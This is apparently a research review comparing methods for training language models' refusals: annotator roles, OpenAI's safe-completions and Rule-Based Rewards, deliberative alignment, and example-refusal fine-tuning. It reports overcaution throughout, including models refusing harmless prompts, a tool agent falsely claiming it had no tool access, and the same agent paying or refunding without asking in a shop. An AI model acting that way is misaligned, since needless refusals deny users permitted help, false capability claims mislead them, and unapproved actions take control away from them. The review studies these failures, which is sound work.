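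The scale could explain some of this. If a prompt deserves a score near 100, careless ratings can only be too low, so careless annotators will look lenient. But a developer who averages the ratings would still underestimate the harm. The researchers haven't tested whether removing these annotators produces a better reward model.

These figures come from ratings of single items, and the researchers accept that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes easier. It is probably easier when one reply refuses and the other answers fully, but less so when both refuse and differ only in tone.

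### Whose opinion a label represents

Annotators may define "helpful" differently from the developer. Ghafouri's team point out that the word can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Checking each annotator's consistency won't detect this, because each can apply their own definition reliably.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make clear what role annotators should play. Annotators may apply the developer's judgment to new cases, provide independent evidence on questions such as whether a reply is harmful, or decide on the public's behalf what the model should do. OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly took the first approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the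 time. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement, which Coyne classifies as a search for evidence.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the right role for annotators in each. For refusals, trained annotators could reasonably apply the developer's policy to judge whether a model should refuse. A separate group who resemble the model's users could then compare two refusals of the same request and say which would help them more. An Arena vote combines both questions, so a refusal can lose because the voter wanted the forbidden answer or because the refusal was rude.

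Asking users still wouldn't show whether a refusal did them any good. With should-not refusals, other people's interests matter too. A stalker who asks for a former partner's address would gain most from getting it, but the refusal is meant to protect the former partner.

Refusals are easier to test when the model can't do what was asked, because the user and the developer usually want the same thing. A researcher could give people a real task, such as finding out when a local shop opens, and have a chatbot respond with a flat refusal, an explanation, a suggestion of where to look, or a vague reply that doesn't admit it lacks the answer. The researcher would record how people rated the reply, whether they then found the right answer, and how long it took. If the vague reply got the best ratings but left the most people with the wrong opening time, training on the ratings would make the model's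 refusals worse. None of the studies of users and annotators described here measured what people did after a refusal.

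## Does the gain come from reinforcement learning or from what the reward measures?

Developers can decide what a good refusal should contain and build a reward that scores it, rather than rewarding whatever annotators like. OpenAI described two such rewards, one in 2024 and one in 2025, based on nearly opposite ideas of a good refusal. It applied both through reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, and each time the model's refusals came to resemble what the reward scored highly.

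### Safe-completions

OpenAI had long trained its models to answer or refuse requests based on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests about igniting fireworks material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but the first was worded like an engineering problem and the second began "Tell me how to." OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second outright.

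Safe-completions, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, evaluates the reply instead of the request. Given the engineering version of the request, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and explained why. It pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A reasoning model reads a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and a reply. The researchers discard unsafe replies, remove the policy from the prompt, and fine-tune on the remaining examples. Previously, they instructed the model to choose between complying and refusing. For safe-completions, they gave it three options: answer fully, give general guidance that stays within the policy, or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives.

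In the reinforcement learning stage, reward models score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and training multiplies the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked. It can also earn one indirectly, by giving a well-reasoned refusal with relevant alternatives. Suppose a user asks for instructions that the policy forbids. With invented scores, three possible replies compare as follows:

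| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum | Reward for the decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Informative refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Unsafe full answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the reward measures only the decision, the hard refusal and the informative one both get full marks, so the model gets no extra reward for explaining itself. Multiplying the scores gives the informative refusal five times the reward of the hard one. Adding them would also rank the informative refusal first, but it would reward the unsafe answer almost as much as the hard refusal.

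Minor violations of the policy lower the safety score without reducing it to zero. A reply that reveals slightly too much might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, giving a reward of 0.54, which narrowly beats the informative refusal. A reply that helpful beats a hard refusal whenever its safety score is above 0.11, but needs a safety score above 0.56 to beat an informative one. Under this reward, a model that has learned to refuse well has less to gain from an unsafe answer.

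The reward also favors partial help that stays within the policy, whereas the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked such help below every other kind of refusal.

### What the reviewers preferred

Yuan's team ran a blind comparison of two models resembling OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the older refusal training and the other with safe-completions. All 2,000 prompts concerned illicit behavior.

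| Human judgment | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The remaining 17 percent of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model when they weighed helpfulness and safety together, and they rated a third fewer of its replies as clearly unsafe.

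The prompts ranged from harmless to malicious, and the researchers don't split the human results by intent, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from refusals. They do split their automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts. Among safe replies, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on the 1-to-4 scale for malicious prompts and only slightly for others. A hard refusal scores 1, so much of the rise probably came from refusals that now included advice or an alternative. Some of it may have come from partial answers, because the model that classified the prompts tended to label ambiguous ones malicious.

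A refusal can contain an alternative and still be of little use. In one of the SFT examples, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out of a store with earbuds in their bag. The reply explains that this is illegal and recommends saving up to buy a pair. Few people who ask that question will find the suggestion helpful.

Both models went through reinforcement learning, so the result shows the value of a better training target rather than of reinforcement learning itself. The researchers changed the SFT examples and the reward together, so the result doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. They also rewrote the policy on illicit behavior to allow some general information that the old one prohibited, and they don't say which policy the refusal-trained model followed.

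Separating these effects would require at least two more models: one trained with the new examples and the old reward, and one with the old examples and the new reward. An earlier OpenAI study made almost exactly this comparison, though its target was a different style of refusal.

### What went wrong with human labels

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) first tried to teach refusals through ordinary RLHF. Their annotators had worked on similar safety prompts for months and had detailed instructions. For each prompt, they sampled four replies, rated them from 1 to 7, and supplied an ideal reply for SFT.

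The first model trained on these ratings refused every harmless prompt in the researchers' test set. The researchers had asked annotators to collect varied replies but hadn't told them how often to include a needless refusal. As a result, only a third of the harmless prompts came with one, and the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The reward model learned to score refusing a harmless request almost as highly as answering it helpfully.

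Safety comparisons made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's data, but the imbalance still ruined the language model. The researchers fixed it by adding refusals, drawn from a handwritten list of about 50, as examples of bad responses to harmless prompts. They used the corrected data for all the results that follow.

Annotators also brought in their own preferences. In one experiment on self-harm, some favored replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Correcting a preference like this can require relabeling the data or collecting more, and developers may not notice it until they have trained the model.

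### Scoring the parts of a refusal

Rule-Based Rewards replaces the safety ratings with a checklist. The researchers wrote 21 statements that a grader could judge true or false, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticizes the user's request." Another language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given reply. The total reward is

reward = score for helpfulness + Σ (weight × probability that a statement is true)

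The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons that include no unsafe requests. The sum also includes the probability that the reply falls into each of five broader classes, such as "ideal" or "contains forbidden content."

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a reply with the forbidden content. The rules determine their order, so nobody has to rank them. The loss on each pair is

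loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply)

Training adjusts the weights until the ideal refusal scores at least 1 point higher than a preachy one. If they score 2.0 and 1.4, the loss is 0.4, the amount by which the gap falls short of 1. There are so few weights that training takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The researchers still had to check the grader, so they labeled 518 replies by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader then judged the statements correctly 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 44 percent for the smallest.

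The rules are strict about length. For criminal advice, for example, an ideal refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, and any further content counts against it. When asked how to make a bomb, a model trained only for helpfulness declined, mentioned people's safety and offered to help with something else. The researchers labeled this a bad, judgmental refusal and gave "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request" as an example of an ideal reply. That reply would get the lowest score on the helpfulness scale OpenAI used a year later for safe-completions.

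Self-harm was an exception. The rules for it required an apology that acknowledged the user's feelings, along with gentle encouragement to seek professional help. Replies still scored lower if they listed specific resources, which would include the hotline number that some annotators had favored.

### Rules against human feedback

The researchers compared three large models on about 350 prompts, rating the replies themselves without knowing which model had written them.

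| Training | Unsafe replies | False refusals | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
| RLHF with human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of replies that weren't unsafe and the share of harmless prompts that the model didn't refuse. By this measure, the model trained on human safety labels did worse than the one trained without safety labels. But the score gives needless refusals and unsafe replies equal weight, and a developer who worries more about unsafe replies might choose the model trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the grader found no forbidden content in 99.8 percent of that model's replies, compared with 96.0 percent for Rule-Based Rewards.

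The comparison uses only one set of human labels, which had already needed major corrections, so it doesn't show that human labels always produce overcautious models. A smaller model trained on the same labels refused about 25 percent of harmless prompts. Adding the rules to its reward lowered that to about 8 percent.

### Changing the examples and the reward separately

Mu's team also trained several versions of the smaller model with different combinations of SFT examples and rewards, all using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. They measured how often each version gave an ideal refusal to requests that called for a hard refusal.

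| Example refusals in SFT | Reward in reinforcement learning | Ideal refusals after SFT | Ideal refusals after RL | Unsafe replies after RL | False refusals after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helpfulness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| Written by a model | Helpfulness | 56.2% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| None | Helpfulness and rules | 0.0% | 61.7% | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| Written by a model | Helpfulness and rules | 56.2% | 76.7% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
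| Supplied by annotators | Human comparisons of helpfulness and safety | 53.9% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 24.7% |

(The paper's own table seems to swap the headings for unsafe replies and false refusals in these rows. The figures here follow its text.)

In the second row, reinforcement learning removed the refusal style that SFT had taught. The share of refusals that were ideal fell from 56.2 percent after SFT to zero after reinforcement learning with a reward for helpfulness alone. Unsafe replies hardly changed, going from 10.3 to 10.8 percent, so the model hadn't just started to comply. It stopped wording its refusals in the prescribed way because the helpfulness reward didn't distinguish ideal refusals from flawed ones.

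Adding the rules to the reward, with the same SFT examples, raised the share from 0.0 to 76.7 percent, so the whole difference comes from what the reward measured.

The weight given to the rules matters almost as much. In another experiment, the researchers set the weights by hand instead of fitting them. With small weights, 2.9 percent of the refusals were ideal. Multiplying all the weights by ten raised the share to 67.5 percent, presumably because the helpfulness score had outweighed the rules when their weights were small.

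Adding example refusals to SFT still helped when the reward included the rules, raising the share of ideal refusals from 61.7 to 76.7 percent and nearly halving false refusals. But the model learned most of the style without them. In *Abstain-R1*, by contrast, reinforcement learning without SFT taught a model to refuse but rarely to explain what was missing. The difference may be that one short apology fits almost any forbidden request, while a useful explanation has to fit the particular question. The checklist also gives partial credit, so a model that rarely writes an ideal refusal can improve one feature at a time.

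The last row is unusually direct evidence on what human feedback adds to SFT, because annotators supplied both the example refusals and the comparisons under the same guidelines. RLHF raised the share of ideal refusals by 40 percentage points, to 93.8 percent, well above the share the rules achieved. Some of that gain may come from refusing more often, since a reply that complies can't be an ideal refusal. Even so, human feedback can evidently change how a model words its refusals. Here it trained the model to say as little as possible, because the guidelines gave a short refusal the top rating of 7.

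Human feedback needed many labels to do this. When the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 replies, as many as they had labeled for the rules, only 1.2 percent of refusals were ideal after RLHF. The comparison is rough because different people labeled the two sets, but the gap is very large.

The mix of training prompts also matters. The rules initially did poorly on refusals related to self-harm, which made up a small share of the prompts. Increasing that share improved the style of those refusals without making the model less safe or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

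### Which stage does the work in deliberative alignment

*Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the two-stage training that OpenAI developed for its o-series models, which reason in writing before they reply. Safe-completions later built on this training. In the SFT stage, the model learns the content of the safety policies by imitating reasoning that refers to them. In the reinforcement learning stage, a reward model with access to the policies scores the replies. People write the policies but don't label any of the training replies.

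Guan, Joglekar and colleagues also tested what each stage contributes. They report in their introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, that SFT on the reasoning provides "a strong prior" and that reinforcement learning then refines the model's reasoning about safety. The introduction doesn't give the size of either effect or show that either stage makes refusals more useful.

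An example from OpenAI suggests that combining supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee informative refusals. A user sends an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. OpenAI's o1 model decodes the message, notices the trick and reasons through the policy in some detail, then replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." OpenAI notes that this follows its style guidelines for hard refusals. The reasons that might have made the refusal informative appeared only in the model's private reasoning. Safe-completions kept both stages but changed the SFT targets and the reward, and the refusals became longer and more helpful.

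Later work on reasoning models also finds that both stages matter, though it mostly measures safety. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning without a supervised stage left a safety gap of more than 10 percent in models of three sizes. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a small model earned higher rewards throughout reinforcement learning when it had gone through supervised fine-tuning first, though higher training rewards are weaker evidence than better results on a separate test.

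*Beyond SFT* (2025) compares several SFT datasets and finds that only one consistently made models safer. That dataset helped one family of models much more than another. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is the more general method because it doesn't need high-quality example replies. But *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) finds that safety training with either method commonly makes reasoning models refuse too much.

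### How much of the signal still comes from people

Across these OpenAI methods, people increasingly wrote the standard for a good reply and models applied it. For ordinary RLHF, annotators rated four replies to each of nearly 6,000 safety prompts. Rule-Based Rewards needed 518 labeled replies, plus the human comparisons behind its helpfulness score. Deliberative alignment used no human labels for its safety training. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether people or models made the judgments behind the two reward scores for safe-completions. The reviewers who preferred safe-completions judged the finished models, so their preference isn't evidence that human feedback during training produced the improvement.

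Anthropic may have used a similar approach in 2025. According to Yuan and colleagues, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published that February, describes training that favors replies that are both within policy and more helpful. Unlike safe-completions, this training doesn't optimize an explicit combination of scores.

Written standards also have weaknesses. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that rules written like code can make a model too strict. Its example is an instructor who wants students to attack a simple, self-hosted practice website. A model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would refuse to help, even though the exercise is harmless. Rules about style would not prevent this mistake, because the refusal could be short and polite.

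Mu's team expects rules to work best for qualities that are easy to check, and suggests combining them with human comparisons for those that aren't. It is easy to check whether a refusal contains an alternative, but harder to check whether the alternative is good, as the advice to save up for earbuds shows. Human comparisons could plausibly add the most in judging how good the alternative is. Neither OpenAI study tested this by having people compare two informative refusals during training.

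## How far can better example refusals go without preference training?

Any gain from preference training over SFT depends on the examples the SFT model learned from, and in several of the comparisons so far those examples were poor. Robinson and Rivera's baseline had no written refusals to imitate, and Cheng's team taught theirs one fixed phrase. Four studies show how much developers can gain by improving the examples. None of them had people rate how useful the refusals were, so their evidence is mostly about the decision whether to refuse.

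### A few hundred refusals go a long way

In 2023, open models trained to follow instructions often followed harmful ones too. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, read 50 replies from one such model to malicious requests and judged 44 unsafe. To fix this, they took 2,000 provocative questions from an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies (mostly refusals), and reviewed them by hand. They wanted new replies because those in existing preference datasets were often too generic to be reasonable refusals. They then fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples plus between 100 and 2,000 of the new ones.

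As few as 100 safety examples made replies less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful, with no clear loss of general ability. Similarly, Jain's team got a model to decline most questions about recent events with refusals in only about 1 percent of its supervised fine-tuning data.

Training on more example refusals led to more false refusals. After training on 2,000 examples, LLaMA 7B gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few prompts of this kind.

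Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful commands ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse harmful commands did.

### Leaving out "I'm sorry, but I can't"

Most of the refusals in the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data open with a stock statement and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part teaches a model. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 256 of these examples in several versions, including one with only the statement, one with only the reason, and one with both. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary examples and fine-tuned four base models.

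The table shows how often each model failed to properly answer harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest and a similar test, OKTest. A language model judged the replies and counted evasive ones as refusals. Its judgments agreed well with human labels (kappa of 0.81).

| Model | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 48% | 24% |
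| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 53% | 29% |

Dropping the statement cut false refusals by 20 to 25 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. Reasons cut to a single sentence, about as long as the statements, worked roughly as well as full ones, so length doesn't explain the effect.

Safety hardly changed. On four sets of harder prompts, many of them jailbreaks, the reason-only models complied slightly less often on average than models trained on both parts. They did worse on MaliciousInstruct, a set of plainly harmful requests, where compliance rose from 2 to 6 percent for Llama and from 0 to 6 percent for Mistral. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the reason-only models' compliance on the same test was 2 and 0 percent, so part of the increase may be due to the choice of judge.

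Any fixed opening seems to cause the trouble, not just an apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama's false refusals rose from 35 to 55 percent. A model can apparently learn to link a stock opening to alarming words in the prompt, and once it has written the opening, it will most likely refuse. In another experiment, they added the statement only to the 51 or so training refusals whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88 to 72 percent. Each word had only 50 test prompts, but compliance dropped for the targeted words in all four models.

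Some of the rewritten refusals named the problem with the request, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal, while others referred only to "this kind of behavior." Training on the specific reasons led to 9 to 15 points fewer false refusals than training on the generic ones. The wording of example refusals can therefore change which requests a model refuses, even when the prompts stay the same. An SFT baseline trained on stock refusals may make the method look worse at deciding when to refuse than it needs to be.

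We don't know whether users would like these refusals. When asked how to blow up a house, the reason-only model replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, but didn't say that it wouldn't help. Participants in Zheng's experiment preferred refusals with a reason to bare ones, but some people might find a reason on its own preachy. The method also helps less with cannot-refusals, because the reason often already tells the user that the model can't help. For example, "I don't know where you live" both declines the bakery question and explains why.

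### Fitting the answers to what the model knows

For cannot-refusals, the obvious weakness of SFT is that the examples may require facts the model never learned, which teaches it to guess. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed such facts from the examples. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works in four steps:

1. A strong model (GPT-5 mini) splits each example answer into separate claims.
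2. It writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions draw a matching answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

One example answer included the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered 27 percent all ten times, so the method removed the figure from the example. Across 3,467 examples, the method removed about a fifth of the factual claims and turned 302 answers into refusals.

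The researchers tested the result on UnknownBench, which has three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions it refused. Because the halves are equal, these two figures also give the share of answerable questions that the model needlessly refused:

needless refusals = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

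Each cell below shows standard SFT first, then Recall Rewrite.

| Unanswerable questions | Precision | Recall | Needless refusals | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a false premise | 83.1% → 74.0% | 56.6% → 64.1% | 12% → 23% | 72.6% → 70.8% |
| About invented concepts | 79.0% → 71.4% | 43.9% → 66.3% | 12% → 27% | 66.1% → 69.9% |
| With invented words swapped in | 67.7% → 62.6% | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24% → 47% | 63.3% → 65.9% |

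Recall Rewrite caught more unanswerable questions on all three sets, but it also roughly doubled the needless refusals. Decision accuracy rose by about three or four points on two sets and fell by two on the other. Most of the change came from the model refusing more readily.

The refusals were better targeted when people asked for biographies. The model declined 252 of 500 requests. For 224 of those 252 people, fewer than 40 percent of the standard SFT model's claims were true, and the standard model described only one of the 252 mostly correctly.

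In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues trained three versions on the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers, varying only how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model knew. The version trained on known claims declined 214 of the 500 biographies. With half the claims known, it declined 13, and with none known, 4. Example refusals evidently have little effect on such questions if the other examples still train the model to guess. This strongly supports Schulman's argument about mismatched knowledge, though it comes from one base model and one dataset. It also shows that SFT can correct much of the problem without any reward.

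The training refusals were poorly worded. Nearly all of them used the same sentence, "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information," and the model learned to use it where it made no sense. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Some of this comes from careless rewriting. In 114 of the 302 training refusals, GPT-5 mini had declined even though it had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims, and in seven it had removed nothing.

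The study also gives a rough comparison with preference training. The official Olmo 3 7B model declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning. The same base model declined 120 after training with Recall Rewrite. The sources supported 31 percent of the claims the model made after Olmo's SFT, 46 percent after DPO, 52 percent after reinforcement learning and 47 percent after Recall Rewrite. By this measure, a few thousand carefully edited examples did about as well as Olmo's DPO stage. But the training data differed in many other ways, and each model answered a different set of requests, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

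### Unwanted refusals in public data

Developers who download their training data may also teach refusals they never intended. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B to use software tools such as a calendar or a mailbox. Their first dataset had about 21,000 examples, 15,000 of them from public collections. In their own tests, the model completed more than 99 percent of tasks like those in its training data and about 80 percent on two less familiar sets. But on part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an outside test of tool use, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 31.4 percent. The model used no tool for 374 of 400 simple requests that each needed one, and 255 of those 374 replies included a false claim that it had no access to the tool provided.

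The drop in accuracy came from a small share of the data, about 780 examples in one public collection that contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that..." After the researchers removed 1,751 public examples with stock refusals and limited the number of examples that opened without using a tool, accuracy recovered to 84.8 percent.

Filtering also removed examples of justified refusals. Out of 240 requests that none of the available tools could serve, the original model declined 213, and the model trained on filtered data declined 180. Adding tasks that lacked the necessary tool didn't help, because the test always offers a tool that looks relevant. Adding 1,500 examples in which the available tools were related to the request but couldn't fulfill it raised the number declined to 215, about as many as the original model. The researchers generated 6,000 candidates for these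 examples and selected from the 3,831 that the original model declined.

Along with that improvement, the model more often paid, canceled or refunded without asking in an online shop it had never seen in training, doing so 64 times, up from 24.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tried DPO, comparing it with a control that continued SFT for the same number of steps. A program built the 7,580 preference pairs, so no human preferences were involved. In the shop, the DPO model was more careful, taking 5 unapproved actions against the control's 24, but its task completion rate was 17 percentage points lower. It also declined fewer unsuitable requests, 165 against 186. Every pair that included a stock refusal ranked it below using a tool, and no pair taught the model to decline an unsuitable request. The researchers cite *When2Call*, a study in which preference training on whether to call a tool, ask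 a question or decline did beat SFT, so the choice of pairs may explain the result.

### What the data cost

Computing time is a minor consideration for models this small. Kovalenko and Redchych needed about 10 hours on one graphics processor for SFT and another 2.5 to 4 hours for DPO. The two methods differ more in the cost of their data.

We have to estimate the price of a handwritten refusal. If an annotator earns $30 an hour and, as in the earlier budget example, needs ten minutes to write a refusal and two to compare a pair of replies, a written refusal costs $5 and a comparison costs $1. That comparison price is at the low end of Lambert's range for human comparisons. Picking the best of n replies takes n − 1 comparisons.

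| Method | Done by people | Done by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Write or rewrite one example | $5 | About 1 cent |
| Compare two refusals | $1 | Under 1 cent |
| Keep the best of 8 | $7 | Under 7 cents |
| Keep the best of 29 | $28 | Under 28 cents |

The price for rewriting by a model comes from Becker and colleagues, who paid $43.98 to process 3,468 examples. The other model prices are based on Lambert's estimate and exclude the small cost of generating the replies.

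If a model writes an informative refusal 10 percent of the time, a developer needs 29 samples for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. At 1 percent, the developer needs 299. When good refusals are rare, paying someone to write them is much cheaper than paying someone to search for them. Once the model writes them fairly often, the developer can sample several responses and use a judge model to choose among them.

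A comparison costs less than a written refusal but gives the model less information, since it only shows which of two replies is better. At these prices, the 256 refusals that Kim and Kim used would cost $1,280 to write by hand. Teaching a style of refusal through human feedback took thousands of labels in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards study.

Examples written or rewritten by models need checking, though, because such text introduced stock openings, needless refusals and false claims about missing tools into these datasets.

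### Which gains might disappear

Only one of the gains in the table below has faced a stronger SFT baseline. The other verdicts are inferences from the studies above.

| Reported gain | Stronger SFT baseline | Likely effect on the gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstain-R1*: more refusals that correctly explain the problem | More example refusals with explanations | Removes it | Tested |
| Robinson and Rivera: refusals rated 4.6 against 2.5 | The same informative refusals, without RLHF | Could remove most of it | Inference |
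| Zhao and colleagues: better recognition of missing evidence | Examples with written reasoning | Could shrink it | Inference |
| Neuwinger and colleagues: fewer false refusals after DPO | Refusals without a stock opening that name the specific problem | Could remove part of it | Inference |
| Mu and colleagues: more refusals in the prescribed style after RLHF | More uniform example refusals | Could remove much of it, but might add false refusals | Inference |
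| Cheng and colleagues: fewer needless refusals after preference training | Answers limited to what the model knows | Probably little, since Recall Rewrite increased needless refusals | Inference |

The effect of better examples on Neuwinger's result would be easy to test by training a second SFT model on the team's example replies, with any stock openings removed and a specific reason given in each refusal. If this model's false refusals fell as far as they did after DPO, with no rise in unsafe answers, DPO had mainly been compensating for a fault in the examples. Running DPO on the second model would show whether the preference pairs improved its refusals further.
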